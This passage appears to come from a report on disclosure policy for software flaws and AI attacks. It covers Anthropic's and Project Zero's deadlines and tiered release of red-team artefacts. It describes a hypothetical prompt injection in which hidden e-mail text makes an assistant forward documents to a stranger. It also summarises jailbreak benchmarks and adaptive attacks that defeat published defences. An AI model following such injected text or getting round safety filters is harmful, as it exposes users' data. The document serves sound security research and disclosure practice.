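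Anthropic's dates are less certain because two rules in its policy are hard to reconcile. Anthropic aims to "share details publicly with defenders" at the deadline or when a patch comes out, whichever is first. It also says it will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing "full technical details". The table treats these as two stages, a limited announcement and then the complete account. It's still unclear what happens if the deadline passes without a patch. Anthropic might publish everything on day 30, or it might hold back the most dangerous details until 30 days after a patch that may never come. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, had pointed out the same problem in the earlier version of the policy, which had the same wording but used 90 and 45 days (Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*).

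In the example, a 14-day extension would give a maintainer fixing a critical flaw until day 44, still three days before the fix is ready. A maintainer fixing a less severe flaw would have until day 59 and could release the fix in time.

### Anthropic's record so far

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws that Claude finds in open-source software, which gives some idea of how deadlines work when one finder sends thousands of reports. By 2 November 2026, it had disclosed 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them (Anthropic, 2026). The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* gave the figures for 22 May as 1,596 flaws, 281 projects and 97 patches. The patched share rose from about 6 per cent to 12 per cent between those dates.

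These percentages make maintainers look slower than they are, because many of the reports are new. Suppose maintainers fix every flaw 60 days after hearing of it, and a finder sends 1,000 reports in spring and another 1,000 in October. At the start of November, only half the flaws will have patches, even though nobody has neglected a report. Anthropic calls the number of patches a lagging indicator.

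New reports can't explain the whole gap, however. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of those early flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. This estimate is rough because Anthropic removed duplicates from its totals in November (Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026)) and may have counted some in May. Some reports may also need no patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first, and it warns that these may include false positives.

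In May, Anthropic gave a much more encouraging figure of about two weeks, on average, to patch a high-severity flaw (Shivam, in *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000+ vulnerabilities, flags security bottleneck*). This average can include only flaws that already have a patch, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

Anthropic has not always published its findings on time. Its public ledger lists a hash for each finding, which is a short code calculated from the finding's details. Once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that nobody has altered them, but the ledger doesn't force Anthropic to reveal them. In June, Garrity found ten entries that had passed the 90-day limit without any details appearing, and another 168 that would reach it within a month. He later reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) that Anthropic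 then left the ledger unchanged until about the end of August. Anthropic therefore can't have revealed those findings there on schedule, though some of the maintainers may have had extensions.

When Anthropic shortened its future deadlines in November, it also gave maintainers 30 more days for high and critical flaws that were already past the 90-day limit, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Its policy allows it to move deadlines in extenuating circumstances, and publishing many serious unpatched flaws at once could have endangered many users. But a maintainer who has seen a 90-day limit pass without consequences has little reason to take a 30-day limit seriously.

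The ledger also shows fewer fixed flaws than the dashboard. In the 2 November data, Garrity found 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 629 on the dashboard (Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026)). Since September, the ledger's count had grown by 15 and the dashboard's by 208. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment before publication. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier had complained that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*).

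### Objections from vendors and maintainers

A fixed deadline can reveal a flaw to attackers before anyone has fixed it. Project Zero consulted the vendors it reports to most often before choosing its dates, and this was their main worry about a sudden change. Its list of 2026 reports suggests they were right to worry. Of the 57 flaws with a known fix time, vendors fixed 19 within 30 days, 36 within 60 and 54 within 90. If vendors still worked at that speed in 2028, two-thirds of flaws like these would become public before a fix was ready.

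Vendors probably won't keep working at that speed, since they were aiming for a 90-day deadline. Some of the delay comes from habits they could change. Apple fixed eight of the flaws on a single day in October and Samsung fixed five on another, which suggests that finished fixes sometimes wait for the next scheduled update. Project Zero chose to shorten the deadline in stages to give vendors time to change such habits. It also thinks secrecy protects users less than it used to, because attackers may find the flaw during the embargo. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys put it more bluntly, saying that the alternative was "letting attackers set the deadline". The strength of this argument depends on how often attackers find the same flaws.

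Vendors also told Project Zero that a strict deadline could distort their priorities. A company with two flaws to fix might start with the one Project Zero is about to publish, even if the other is more dangerous. Project Zero replies that it reports only flaws with a substantial security impact. That makes a bad choice less likely but can't rule it out, because Project Zero doesn't know what other flaws the vendor has to fix. If every finder adopted the same deadline, Project Zero's reports would no longer be more urgent than others, but the vendor would have far more deadlines to meet.

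A 30-day deadline could be too much for small open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that "eventually, the software maintainers are just going to burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteers had fixed every flaw her team reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except for one that took 31. Project Zero's list supports her claim. Of the five fixed reports it shows for the Linux kernel and the four for FreeType, a program for displaying fonts, only one took longer than 30 days.

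Nine reports over a year are a light load compared with the 45 that Anthropic sent to a single project, curl, in one e-mail in November. curl is a tool for transferring data that is part of a huge amount of other software, and its maintainers had signed up for Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that searches open-source code for flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that when the team checked the 45 reports, only 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, 3 were not bugs at all, and 1 had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to read a very long report and write the fix. Stenberg is glad to know about the bugs but may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this minor.

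AI-generated reports can create a lot of work for maintainers, as they did for curl's, but curl isn't an example of harm from a deadline. Anthropic's disclosure deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. Curl's maintainers were also more open than any of the policies above would have required. They posted all 45 reports publicly before they finished checking them, so that others could help.

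A deadline could still cause trouble for a team like this. Curl accepted no vulnerability reports during July 2026, a pause Stenberg called the "summer of bliss". If a finder had tried to report a flaw on 1 July with a strict 30-day limit, the flaw would have become public on 31 July, before curl was accepting reports again.

Anthropic tries to reduce the burden on maintainers by suggesting a patch where it can and agreeing on a pace before sending many findings to one project. Its policy is also to have a person review findings before sending them, although outside firms had checked little more than a third of the reports it had sent by November. These measures probably help more than a longer deadline would. A maintainer who gets ten reports a week and can handle five will fall further behind whether the deadline is 30 days or 90, and the longer deadline only delays when the backlog becomes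 public.

### Which policies cover AI flaws

These policies mainly cover ordinary software. Project Zero's list consists of software such as image decoders, graphics drivers and operating systems. Anthropic's deadlines apply to flaws that Claude finds in other people's code, while flaws that outsiders find in Claude generally fall under a separate policy. OpenAI's outbound policy covers only third-party software. An open-source AI assistant is also software, so Anthropic or OpenAI could report a prompt injection in one under these rules, but neither company mentions this.

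Google's automatic publication could cover some AI flaws. If a prompt injection exposed a user's data and Google paid a bounty of at least $10,000 for it, the report would become public after the fix. Jailbreaks are unlikely to qualify because Google doesn't treat them as vulnerabilities.

The researcher with the e-mail assistant would therefore have to set her own deadline, and she might find a rule like Project Zero's Full 90 easier to apply than 90+30. Under 90+30, she would have to decide whether the vendor had fixed the flaw. If retraining cut the attack's success rate from 40 in 100 to 3 in 100, she and the vendor could argue for months about whether that counted as a fix. Under Full 90, she would publish on day 90 regardless of the success rate, and report that rate.

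The same deadline would work less well for the open-weight model, because some people will still be using the old version on day 90 and for years afterwards. It would work even less well for a jailbreak that reveals how to make a biological weapon, because the answers stay dangerous however long she waits. At the deadline, she could announce that the jailbreak exists and whether the vendor has dealt with it, but withhold the wording and the answers.

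## Publishing in tiers

A researcher with a publication deadline must still decide how much to publish. A study produces material such as prompts, code, logs and results, some of it far more dangerous than the rest. Nobody can attack an e-mail assistant with the figure "40 in 100", but someone could attack it with the hidden sentences, and a program that sends those sentences to thousands of mailboxes would do more harm still. If the researcher had to publish everything or nothing, she would have to either release the program or withhold the figure. Under tiered publication, she can publish the figure, show the sentences to the vendor and keep the program to herself.

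Tiers make sense because different readers need different information. A company choosing an assistant wants to know how often the attack works. The vendor needs the exact wording of the attack to reproduce it, and a peer reviewer needs the transcripts to check the researcher's count. None of these readers benefits from making the attack program public.

### Five steps for dividing a study

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should base the openness of each release on its risk instead of assuming everything will be open. A researcher could apply its criteria in five steps.

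1. List the artefacts. The list should include things that are easy to forget, such as log files, screenshots, demonstration videos and old versions of the code. If she cuts a prompt from the paper but leaves it in a public log, she has published it.
2. Judge each artefact. Severity is how bad the worst realistic outcome would be, and scalability is whether one person could cheaply use the attack on many targets. She also asks whether the attack transfers to other models and whether anyone can patch the flaw. Maple and colleagues suggest a useful test, which is whether the artefact only documents a weakness or substantially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it.
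3. Assign an audience. Each artefact should go to the smallest group that can do something useful with it. She should then look at each group's artefacts together, because two harmless files may reveal a dangerous one when someone combines them.
4. Set a release trigger. This could be a fix, a fixed date or the withdrawal of an old model. Some artefacts may never have one. Writing the trigger down in advance makes it harder for a temporary restriction to become permanent because nobody remembers to lift it.
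5. Record who receives what. The record should give the recipient, the date, the version of the file and the terms. If a file leaks, she knows whom to ask, and if the flaw turns out to be worse than she thought, she knows whom to warn.

### The e-mail assistant, artefact by artefact

Suppose 90 days have passed since the researcher reported her prompt injection. The assistant's vendor has fixed it, but the open-weight model has no patch, and old copies still follow the hidden instructions. The attack also transfers between models and takes almost no effort to repeat. She might divide her study like this.

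| Artefact | Public | Affected vendors | Vetted reviewers | Withheld from everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw class | Yes, so that users can limit what their assistants may send | Yes, so that they can look for the cause | Yes, because they need to know what she claims | Nothing, because this type of flaw is well known |
| Success rates | Yes, because they show the size of the risk and contain no instructions | Yes, so that they can measure whether a fix works | Yes, so that they can compare the rates with the transcripts | Nothing, because leaving out some rates would mislead readers |
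| Sanitised example | Yes, because it shows what happened but doesn't work as an attack | Yes, so that they can warn customers without passing on the real wording | Yes, so that they can check that it is harmless | Nothing, because she has already removed the dangerous part |
| Exact prompts | No, because they still work on the old open-weight model | Yes, so that they can reproduce the flaw | Yes, so that they can confirm that the attack works | Nothing, because vendors and reviewers need the full wording |
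| Automation code | No, because it would let unskilled people attack many mailboxes | Only the part that repeats her 100 trials, so that they can test a fix | The same part, but only on her computer, so that they can check the method without taking a copy | Any part that sends messages in bulk, because nobody needs it to check the result |
| Full transcripts | No, because they contain the exact prompts | Only those from their own product, because the others expose another company's weakness | Yes, so that they can recount the 40 successes | Passwords and access keys, because they prove nothing about the flaw |

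The vendors would have received their share of the details on the day the researcher reported the flaw, and the reviewers would have received theirs when she submitted her paper. Most of the restrictions on what she publishes exist because the attack also works on the old open-weight model. If it had worked only on the hosted assistant, she could have released the exact prompts once the flaw was fixed.

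The sanitised example takes the most work. She has to remove whatever makes the sentences effective but leave enough for a reader to understand the problem. She should also check that neither model still follows the edited sentences, because language models often follow instructions with parts missing.

### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

A benchmark that names the systems it tests makes these choices harder, because attackers can use its results to choose a target. MLCommons released version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2025, keeping the attack wording secret and the tested systems anonymous. The following February, MLCommons (2026) published a taxonomy that sorts attacks by how they work, and it set out to build attack code that others could independently validate. Version 1.0, from October 2026, names the systems and is the first to run the method from start to finish.

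The benchmark measures how much worse a system behaves when someone rewrites a harmful request as a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues chose 264 "seed prompts", which are plainly worded harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards such as violent crime, hate and indiscriminate weapons. They sent these to eight open-weight systems, first unchanged and then rewritten using known jailbreaks. A group of language models together marked each answer as safe or unsafe. The researchers ran 12 attacks but analysed 11, because this automated judge had trouble with the other one.

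Unsafe answers rose on average across the eight systems from 11.08 per cent to 18.65 per cent under attack, a rise of 7.57 percentage points. The rise was about 21 points for the three smaller systems, which implies that it averaged close to zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or failed to understand the rewritten requests. The judge may also have misread their answers.

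MLCommons divided its materials as follows.

| | Published | Kept for authorised review |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each system's overall grade and gap; rates by hazard and by type of attack for all systems together | Each system's results by hazard and by type of attack |
| Attacks | The taxonomy | The specific attacks and the code for them |
| Prompts | How MLCommons chose the seed prompts | The rewritten prompts, and which attack it used on which seed |
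| Automated judge | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates | The models inside it, their instructions and the thresholds they use |

All the attacks came from published research, practitioners' reports or community submissions, so hiding the attacks' names does less to prevent misuse than it would for new attacks. An attacker would still save some work by getting the code, because MLCommons tried different settings for each attack and kept the most successful ones. Secrecy probably does more to prevent developers from gaming the benchmark. A developer who had the exact prompts could train a model to refuse them and earn a better grade without making it safer in general, and one who knew which models made up the judge could tune its answers to score well with them.

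Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible, because they could publish withheld material later but couldn't take back a published result. They therefore judged each item by its worst realistic harm instead of its typical harm. For each hazard, they considered how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether it could be reversed, and whether the content has a lawful use. They also considered how sophisticated the likely attackers are, and whether those attackers lack information or physical materials.

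These questions led to different plans for the two hazards that received the closest scrutiny. For indiscriminate weapons, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than combined results for all systems, because these weapons could cause a catastrophe and a shortage of specialised knowledge partly holds attackers back. For child sexual exploitation, it expects to publish results for each system in future, even though this is the only category whose content has no lawful purpose, because child-safety experts advised that these results would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

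MLCommons currently withholds each system's results for individual hazards because the measurements aren't accurate enough. It had adopted a member organisation's suggestion to publish such sensitive results only with margins of error, but version 1.0 couldn't meet that rule. In a comparison with human judgements, the automated judge marked 37.9 per cent of safe answers as unsafe and 16.4 per cent of unsafe answers as safe. Its output includes no measure of confidence, so a margin of error could account for the small number of prompts but not for the judge's mistakes.

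The samples were also small. Each system answered 24 unaltered requests per hazard, so a single misjudged answer would change its rate by about 4 percentage points. For violent crime, the published rate of 1.56 per cent before any attack represents 3 unsafe answers out of 192 across all eight systems. Rewriting the same 24 requests in several ways produces more answers but doesn't show how a system would handle other requests. A wrong figure could unfairly damage a developer's reputation or persuade a buyer that a dangerous system was safe.

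MLCommons gave the systems' developers 14 days' notice, far less than the 90 days common in coordinated disclosure, but the benchmark contained no new attack for them to defend against. Developers could block publication only if a model's licence or terms prohibited benchmarking, and none did.

### Two studies by independent researchers

Researchers who work alone have no member organisations to consult and must run the tiers themselves. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) describes 41 risk patterns in systems built around language models, most of which Schwarz tested on named commercial models. Schwarz publishes the test protocol, sanitised prompts, scoring rules, summary figures and notes on the redactions, but restricts access to the full transcripts. Schwarz contacted the affected providers about each failure and offers them the transcripts so that they can repair and retest their systems.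 Peer reviewers and editors can see the transcripts in confidence.

In the public examples, Schwarz replaced details such as file paths and credential locations with neutral placeholders, but kept the order of the steps so that readers could see how each failure develops. Restricting the list that matches models to providers achieves little, because the paper names the models and anyone can look up who makes them.

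*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested one model each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 15 conversations, 4 of which ended in a jailbreak. Owiredu-Ashley released the evaluation code, scoring records and conversation logs, though the public logs presumably omit some of the generated content, since the paper says none of it was distributed. The study withholds the attack prompts and the descriptions of two of its five test objectives. Researchers can ask the author for the prompts, and "verified AI safety researchers" can ask for summaries of the two objectives, but the paper doesn't explain how anyone gets verified.

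Unlike Schwarz, Owiredu-Ashley notified no vendor before publication, because the general techniques were already in the research literature and the study had found no new technical vulnerability. This is reasonable for the techniques, since a vendor learns little from being told about one that is already well known. It is harder to justify for the prompts, which Owiredu-Ashley withheld because their exact wording could help attackers. If so, the wording could also help the vendors test their safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and writing to three companies would have taken very little effort.

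Owiredu-Ashley also lists a model trained to write attack prompts among the tools released with the study. Someone with a working prompt generator has less need of the old prompts. A researcher can catch this kind of problem by judging her artefacts together as well as one at a time.

### Proving that an archive hasn't changed

A reader who can't see the restricted files has to trust that they exist and that the researcher hasn't altered them to answer her critics. A cryptographic commitment partly removes the need for this trust. Schwarz offers one to reviewers and affected providers, and the hashes in Anthropic's public ledger work the same way.

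Suppose the researcher puts her 100 transcripts in an archive when she finishes her study, calculates the archive's hash, and prints this short code in her paper. Changing a single letter in one transcript would produce a different code, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to make another archive with the same code. If a reviewer receives the archive a year later and calculates the same code, the archive has not changed since the paper came out.

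The code doesn't reveal what is in a large archive, but it could reveal a text short enough to guess. If she hashed only the hidden sentences, an attacker could hash guesses until one produced the same code. She can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and keeping that number secret until she shares the file. She could also hash each transcript separately, with its own random number, so that she can later release one without the others.

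A matching code shows that the archive is unchanged, not that its contents are true. The researcher could have invented all 100 transcripts before hashing them, or run 300 trials and archived only the 100 most successful. To detect invented transcripts, a reviewer would have to repeat the attack or compare the transcripts with the vendor's logs. Selective reporting is harder if she also publishes a hash of her test plan before the first trial, because she would have to explain any trials that differ from the plan.

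### Checking a result without its prompts

Outsiders can't repeat an experiment exactly without its prompts and code. When MLCommons ran attacks from published papers, it sometimes couldn't reproduce the reported success rates. Maple and colleagues attribute this partly to newer models and partly to different definitions of success, since some studies count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal as a success. MLCommons could find these discrepancies because the attacks were public, but outsiders can test its own figures this way only if it authorises them to see the restricted materials.

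Readers can tell from the published numbers that the judge's error rates don't hold for the whole benchmark, but they would need the withheld answers to work out how often it was wrong there. If the judge had marked 37.9 per cent of all safe answers as unsafe, it would have reported at least 37.9 per cent unsafe answers even for systems that were always safe. Yet it reported only 18.65 per cent under attack. The error rates must therefore come from answers that were harder to judge than most of those in the benchmark, presumably the 859 that people had labelled to check the judge.

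Supporters of tiers reply that a claim can be checked without repeating the test exactly. An outsider could use the public taxonomy, scoring rules and about 12,000 practice prompts to build a similar benchmark. Similar gaps in the results would support the general conclusion that known jailbreaks weaken some systems' safeguards. They wouldn't confirm the figure of 18.65 per cent, which only an authorised reviewer could check.

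Publishing the prompts could also make later replications less useful. If developers trained their models on the prompts, anyone who repeated the test a year later would partly be measuring that training. Some benchmarks require open artefacts despite this risk.

### Who chooses the reviewers

Authorised review is a weak check if the authors choose the reviewers, because they could pick a friend or turn away a known critic. Owiredu-Ashley handles requests personally. One member organisation, which MLCommons doesn't name, has reviewed MLCommons's attack code so far. That review may have been thorough, but readers can't verify it.

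Independent reviewers would be most useful for finding mistakes that authors miss or prefer not to mention. Readers know about one mistake by Maple and colleagues because the team chose to report it. They had meant to exclude any model that had helped create the attacks, but found after running the tests that one of the eight systems had done so. That system's gap may be too large as a result, although they calculate that leaving out the affected attack wouldn't change its grade.

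The best answer to this objection is to let someone else choose the reviewers, as academic conferences already do. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) sets the rules for USENIX Security, a major security conference, in August 2027. Every paper must have an "Open Science" appendix that lists its artefacts and explains how to get them, or why the authors can't provide them. "Adversarial risk" is an acceptable reason not to make an artefact public. Authors should still submit it if at all possible, and the committee members assigned to the paper examine it in confidence. Authors must make public everything they can, or they lose their place at the conference.

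These rules suit the researcher with the e-mail assistant. She would submit her exact prompts and transcripts, mark them as too dangerous to publish, and release the rest. People she didn't choose could check her count before accepting the paper. But they may use the files only to evaluate her submission, so a reader who has doubts two years later can't ask them to look again. A tester who has signed a closed bounty's NDA might not be able to submit even these files. USENIX accepts an NDA as a reason for withholding material but expects the authors to explain the omission.

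USENIX has become less strict about written ethics statements. USENIX Security's 2026 *Ethics and open science policy* required an ethics section, and the conference could reject papers whose authors didn't share their artefacts publicly. USENIX allowed exceptions for cases such as zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that have no fix yet, but still expected authors to share everything else. For 2027, USENIX only recommends the ethics appendix, though reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper and can reject one on those grounds.

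NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, relies more on a general code, the NeurIPS Code of Ethics. It says that models with a high risk of misuse should come with safeguards that allow controlled use, for example by making users accept a code of conduct. The code also informs the checklist that authors complete, according to the NeurIPS handbook. The call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026) explains that ordinary reviewers consider the code when they read a paper, and ethics reviewers mainly look at papers that raise concerns. The programme committee alone decides whether to accept a paper.

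The NeurIPS code gives authors advice about who should be able to use a risky model after its release, while USENIX has a procedure for examining dangerous artefacts before it accepts a paper. The USENIX procedure better addresses the complaint that authors choose their own reviewers.

### Leaks and skilled attackers

Every vendor or reviewer who receives a restricted file could leak it. Testing can expose the prompts too, because sending them to a hosted model puts them on another company's servers. This is one reason MLCommons tested only open-weight systems, where it could control who kept the data.

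A leak gives attackers no more than full publication would, but it may happen before the vendor has a fix, and users might not hear about it. The researcher can reduce the danger by sending each recipient only what they need and by letting reviewers run sensitive code on her computer. She can also make a leak one of her release triggers. If the hidden sentences appeared on a forum, she would warn the public immediately instead of waiting for day 90.

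A skilled attacker may not need a leak. Once the researcher announces that hidden text can make an assistant forward documents, the attacker could try to write his own version. He could also use the MLCommons results to decide which type of attack to try first. The two most effective types produced unsafe answers 35.7 and 32.8 per cent of the time on average, while four others did so between 12 and 14.9 per cent of the time.

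Tiers can't do much to stop someone who can build the tools himself and may already know the technique. Their purpose is to keep finished tools away from the larger number of people who couldn't build them. How well this works depends on how hard it is to turn the published description into an attack. An unskilled attacker will struggle to recreate a complicated program, but if the attack is a few sentences of ordinary English, withholding them hinders him less, because he can write his own and keep rewording them until something works.

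The researcher could also keep the flaw class secret, but defenders need that information more than attackers do. A company that still runs the old open-weight model can protect its users by requiring their approval before the assistant sends anything. If the company doesn't know that hidden text can trigger a message, it has little reason to add that step.

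## Publishing the full method

Supporters of full disclosure would publish the hidden sentences alongside the success rate. They accept that some attackers will use what they publish, but they think secrecy does more harm because it removes the pressure on vendors to fix the flaw, keeps users from knowing about it, and hides little from attackers who can find it themselves.

### Schneier's case against secrecy

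In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, Schneier (2001) answered Scott Culp, a Microsoft security manager who had called full disclosure "information anarchy" and accused researchers of arming hackers. Six years later, in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Schneier argued that keeping a flaw secret protects users only if hackers can't discover it and the vendor will pay to fix it. He thought both assumptions were false.

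Vendors have little reason to fix a secret flaw because it hurts their users far more than it hurts them. If an e-mail assistant leaks a customer's contract, the customer may lose the deal, while the vendor loses at most a subscription. Publishing the flaw also hurts the vendor, through bad publicity that it can end only by releasing a fix.

Schneier supported this with a short history. Researchers at first sent details privately, and vendors ignored them or threatened to sue. Researchers then announced that flaws existed without giving details, and vendors called the flaws "theoretical". Vendors started fixing flaws only when researchers published the full details. This history is a problem for tiered publication, because vendors used to dismiss public summaries that came without a working attack. However, Schneier gave no figures, and many vendors now pay for the kind of report they once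 ignored. Barton-Cooper's unanswered e-mail to xAI suggests that not all vendors have changed.

Schneier also argued that people can't judge their own risk if nobody tells them about it. The column *anti hacking method of full disclosure under attack*, by the team that wrote the security book *Hacking Exposed*, reported that published details were sometimes a system administrator's last hope of getting managers to take security seriously. An administrator who can make the company's AI assistant leak a document in front of the board will probably get a budget faster than one who has only a vague advisory.

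The claim that attackers may already know the method has become stronger now that AI systems find so many flaws. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, proposed treating every security bug found by AI as public. He called such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, replied that the proposal would help the kernel's security team a lot, though he had reservations. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public.

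The kernel developers' reason is that several researchers tend to find these bugs at about the same time, often on the same day. The blog post *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) describes a Linux flaw that two people reported independently, nine hours apart. On the oss-sec mailing list, someone who works on the file-sharing software Samba estimated that the project gets more than one report for perhaps a third of its valid security bugs. All of these reports came from people trying to help, so they show that rediscovery is common but not how often criminals find the same flaws.

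### Publication with and without notice

A researcher who finds a flaw can publish everything that day, or tell the vendor first and publish everything later. Many people who favor publishing full details, including Schneier, also want the vendor to have notice. He thought a head start for the vendor "remains a good idea only as long as full disclosure is the threat". By that standard, Project Zero's deadlines continue the tradition of full disclosure, but a closed bounty with an indefinite NDA does not.

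Shostack + Friends' 2006 blog post *"Faux" Disclosure* objected to Schneier's claim that only full disclosure forces vendors to act, arguing that the threat of disclosure was enough. The two views are close, since a threat that nobody carries out soon stops working. The threat also gave researchers some standing with the people they reported to. Filippo Valsorda used to teach new members of the security team for Go, a programming language, that researchers who reported in confidence were doing the team a favour by not publishing, and that the team therefore owed them a reply and credit. He has since changed his mind, as the title of his *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* shows.

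Immediate publication has an obvious drawback. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quotes another participant in a debate among open-source developers, who complained that public reports add time pressure and "enable attackers", while private ones let a team work at its own pace. Short notice can also cause trouble. *LLM-driven security reports disrupt coordinated disclosure* describes vendors, projects and users scrambling after Copy Fail, another Linux flaw, was disclosed in 2026. jefftk thinks embargoes can increase risk by making a flaw seem less urgent, but still wants very short ones.

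The case for publishing at once is strongest when attackers are already using the flaw or the vendor has refused to act. Neither is true on the day the researcher finds her attack on the e-mail assistant, so publishing immediately would expose users to an attack that a few weeks' notice to the vendor might have prevented.

### Why scientists want the prompts

Publishing an attack in full also lets other researchers reproduce and check the result. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) complained that many jailbreak studies withheld their prompts, kept their code closed or relied on commercial models that kept changing. They built a benchmark of 100 harmful requests and required anyone submitting an attack to supply the attack prompts, which go into a public repository with the models' answers and the automated judge's verdicts. Before publishing, they showed their own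 prompts and results to leading AI companies.

Publishing the models' answers lets readers check how a study counted its successes. Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges with the majority view of three experts on 300 exchanges. A judge that looked for set phrases agreed with the experts only 56 per cent of the time and wrongly marked 64.2 per cent of the acceptable answers as jailbreaks. The judge they chose agreed 90.7 per cent of the time. A reader who sees only a success rate cannot tell which kind of judge produced it. One well-known attack did worse in JailbreakBench than in earlier reports, and Chao and colleagues put this down mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge.

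The repository also made it easy to test one defence against several attacks. The table shows the results when Chao and colleagues gave Vicuna, an open-weight model, a filter that rejects improbable-looking text.

| Type of attack | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Computed string of characters | 80% | 3% |
| Request rewritten by another model | 69% | 69% |
| Popular handwritten template | 90% | 90% |
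| Handwritten template with a computed ending | 89% | 88% |

The filter would have looked nearly perfect if it had been tested only against the computed string. Even these figures may overstate how well it works, because Chao and colleagues reused old prompts and didn't adapt them to the filter.

Within two months of the first version, several other groups, including the Google team behind Gemini 1.5, had used its prompts, judge or list of requests.

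### When published prompts mislead

The usual objection to publishing prompts is that developers can train on them and raise their scores without making their models any safer. This was one reason Maple and colleagues withheld their own prompts.

The best evidence for the objection comes from researchers who favour publication. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In the original tests, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but those tests typically used fixed sets of known prompts or generic automated attacks. Attacks that the researchers adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. One defence, which relied on training a model with examples of attacks, let through 2 per cent of attacks in a standard test but 96 per cent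 of the adapted ones.

Chao and colleagues published their repository partly because they expected developers to make models safer by training on its prompts. That reason is now weaker, because training on a fixed set of attacks did little to stop new ones. They had foreseen a similar problem with their judge and barred entrants from using it to develop attacks or defences.

Nasr and colleagues still conclude that researchers should publish their methods. They admit that others could misuse their automated attack, but write that "not publishing these results would be more dangerous", because people would keep deploying defences that only appear to work. They didn't measure that danger against the risk of misuse. Their results show that an old list of prompts is a poor test of a new defence, whether the list is public or secret. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 participants together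 broke every defence they faced. On a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the human participants 100 per cent. Because a defence needs to be tested by attackers who know how it works and can change their methods, Nasr and colleagues urge people who design defences to release the code and make it easy for others to attack.

A benchmark can also publish some of its prompts and keep the rest private for scoring. MLCommons does this with AILuminate, the safety benchmark its jailbreak benchmark is based on. AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, split between a public practice set and a private test set. Outsiders can study the kinds of prompts it uses, but a model trained on the practice set can't memorise the test.

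### Models that nobody can recall

A fix for an open-weight model will never reach every copy, so a researcher can't make that a condition for publishing. While she waits, companies that built products on the model won't know about the flaw, and an attacker who finds it can exploit it in all of those products. She can't write to companies she has never heard of, so a public announcement may be her only way to warn them.

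Maple and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact, and count the lack of a central patch as a reason for caution.

A general warning is enough for a company that will respond by requiring approval for outgoing messages. A company that wants to filter incoming e-mail would find the attack's exact wording useful for testing, but the filter might not help for long. Nasr and colleagues got past four such filters, three of them more than 90 per cent of the time. The argument from open-weight models therefore supports an early public warning more strongly than it supports printing the attack. Private notice is still worthwhile because it lets the developer prepare a better version and advice for users before the announcement, but there is little reason to continue the embargo after that work is done.

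### Principle, demonstration and tool

People who argue about "publishing the method" may have quite different things in mind. For the e-mail assistant, a researcher could publish any of these:

- The principle is that text in an incoming e-mail can make the assistant send documents to a stranger.
- A demonstration is one case that others can reproduce, with the hidden sentences, the model version and the 40 successes in 100 trials.
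- A working tool is a program that writes new versions of the sentences for other assistants, or sends them to thousands of mailboxes.

Most of the defenders of openness discussed here publish only enough to demonstrate an attack. Chao and colleagues publish prompts that others can rerun, but leave it to the researchers who invented each attack to release the code that generates them. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) comes with source code, but describes the release as a way to reproduce its results "rather than a turnkey attack tool". The Linux kernel developers want less made public. According to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*, someone who reports an AI-found bug should describe it publicly but only mention that a reproducer (code that triggers the bug) exists, and share the reproducer privately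 if the maintainers ask.

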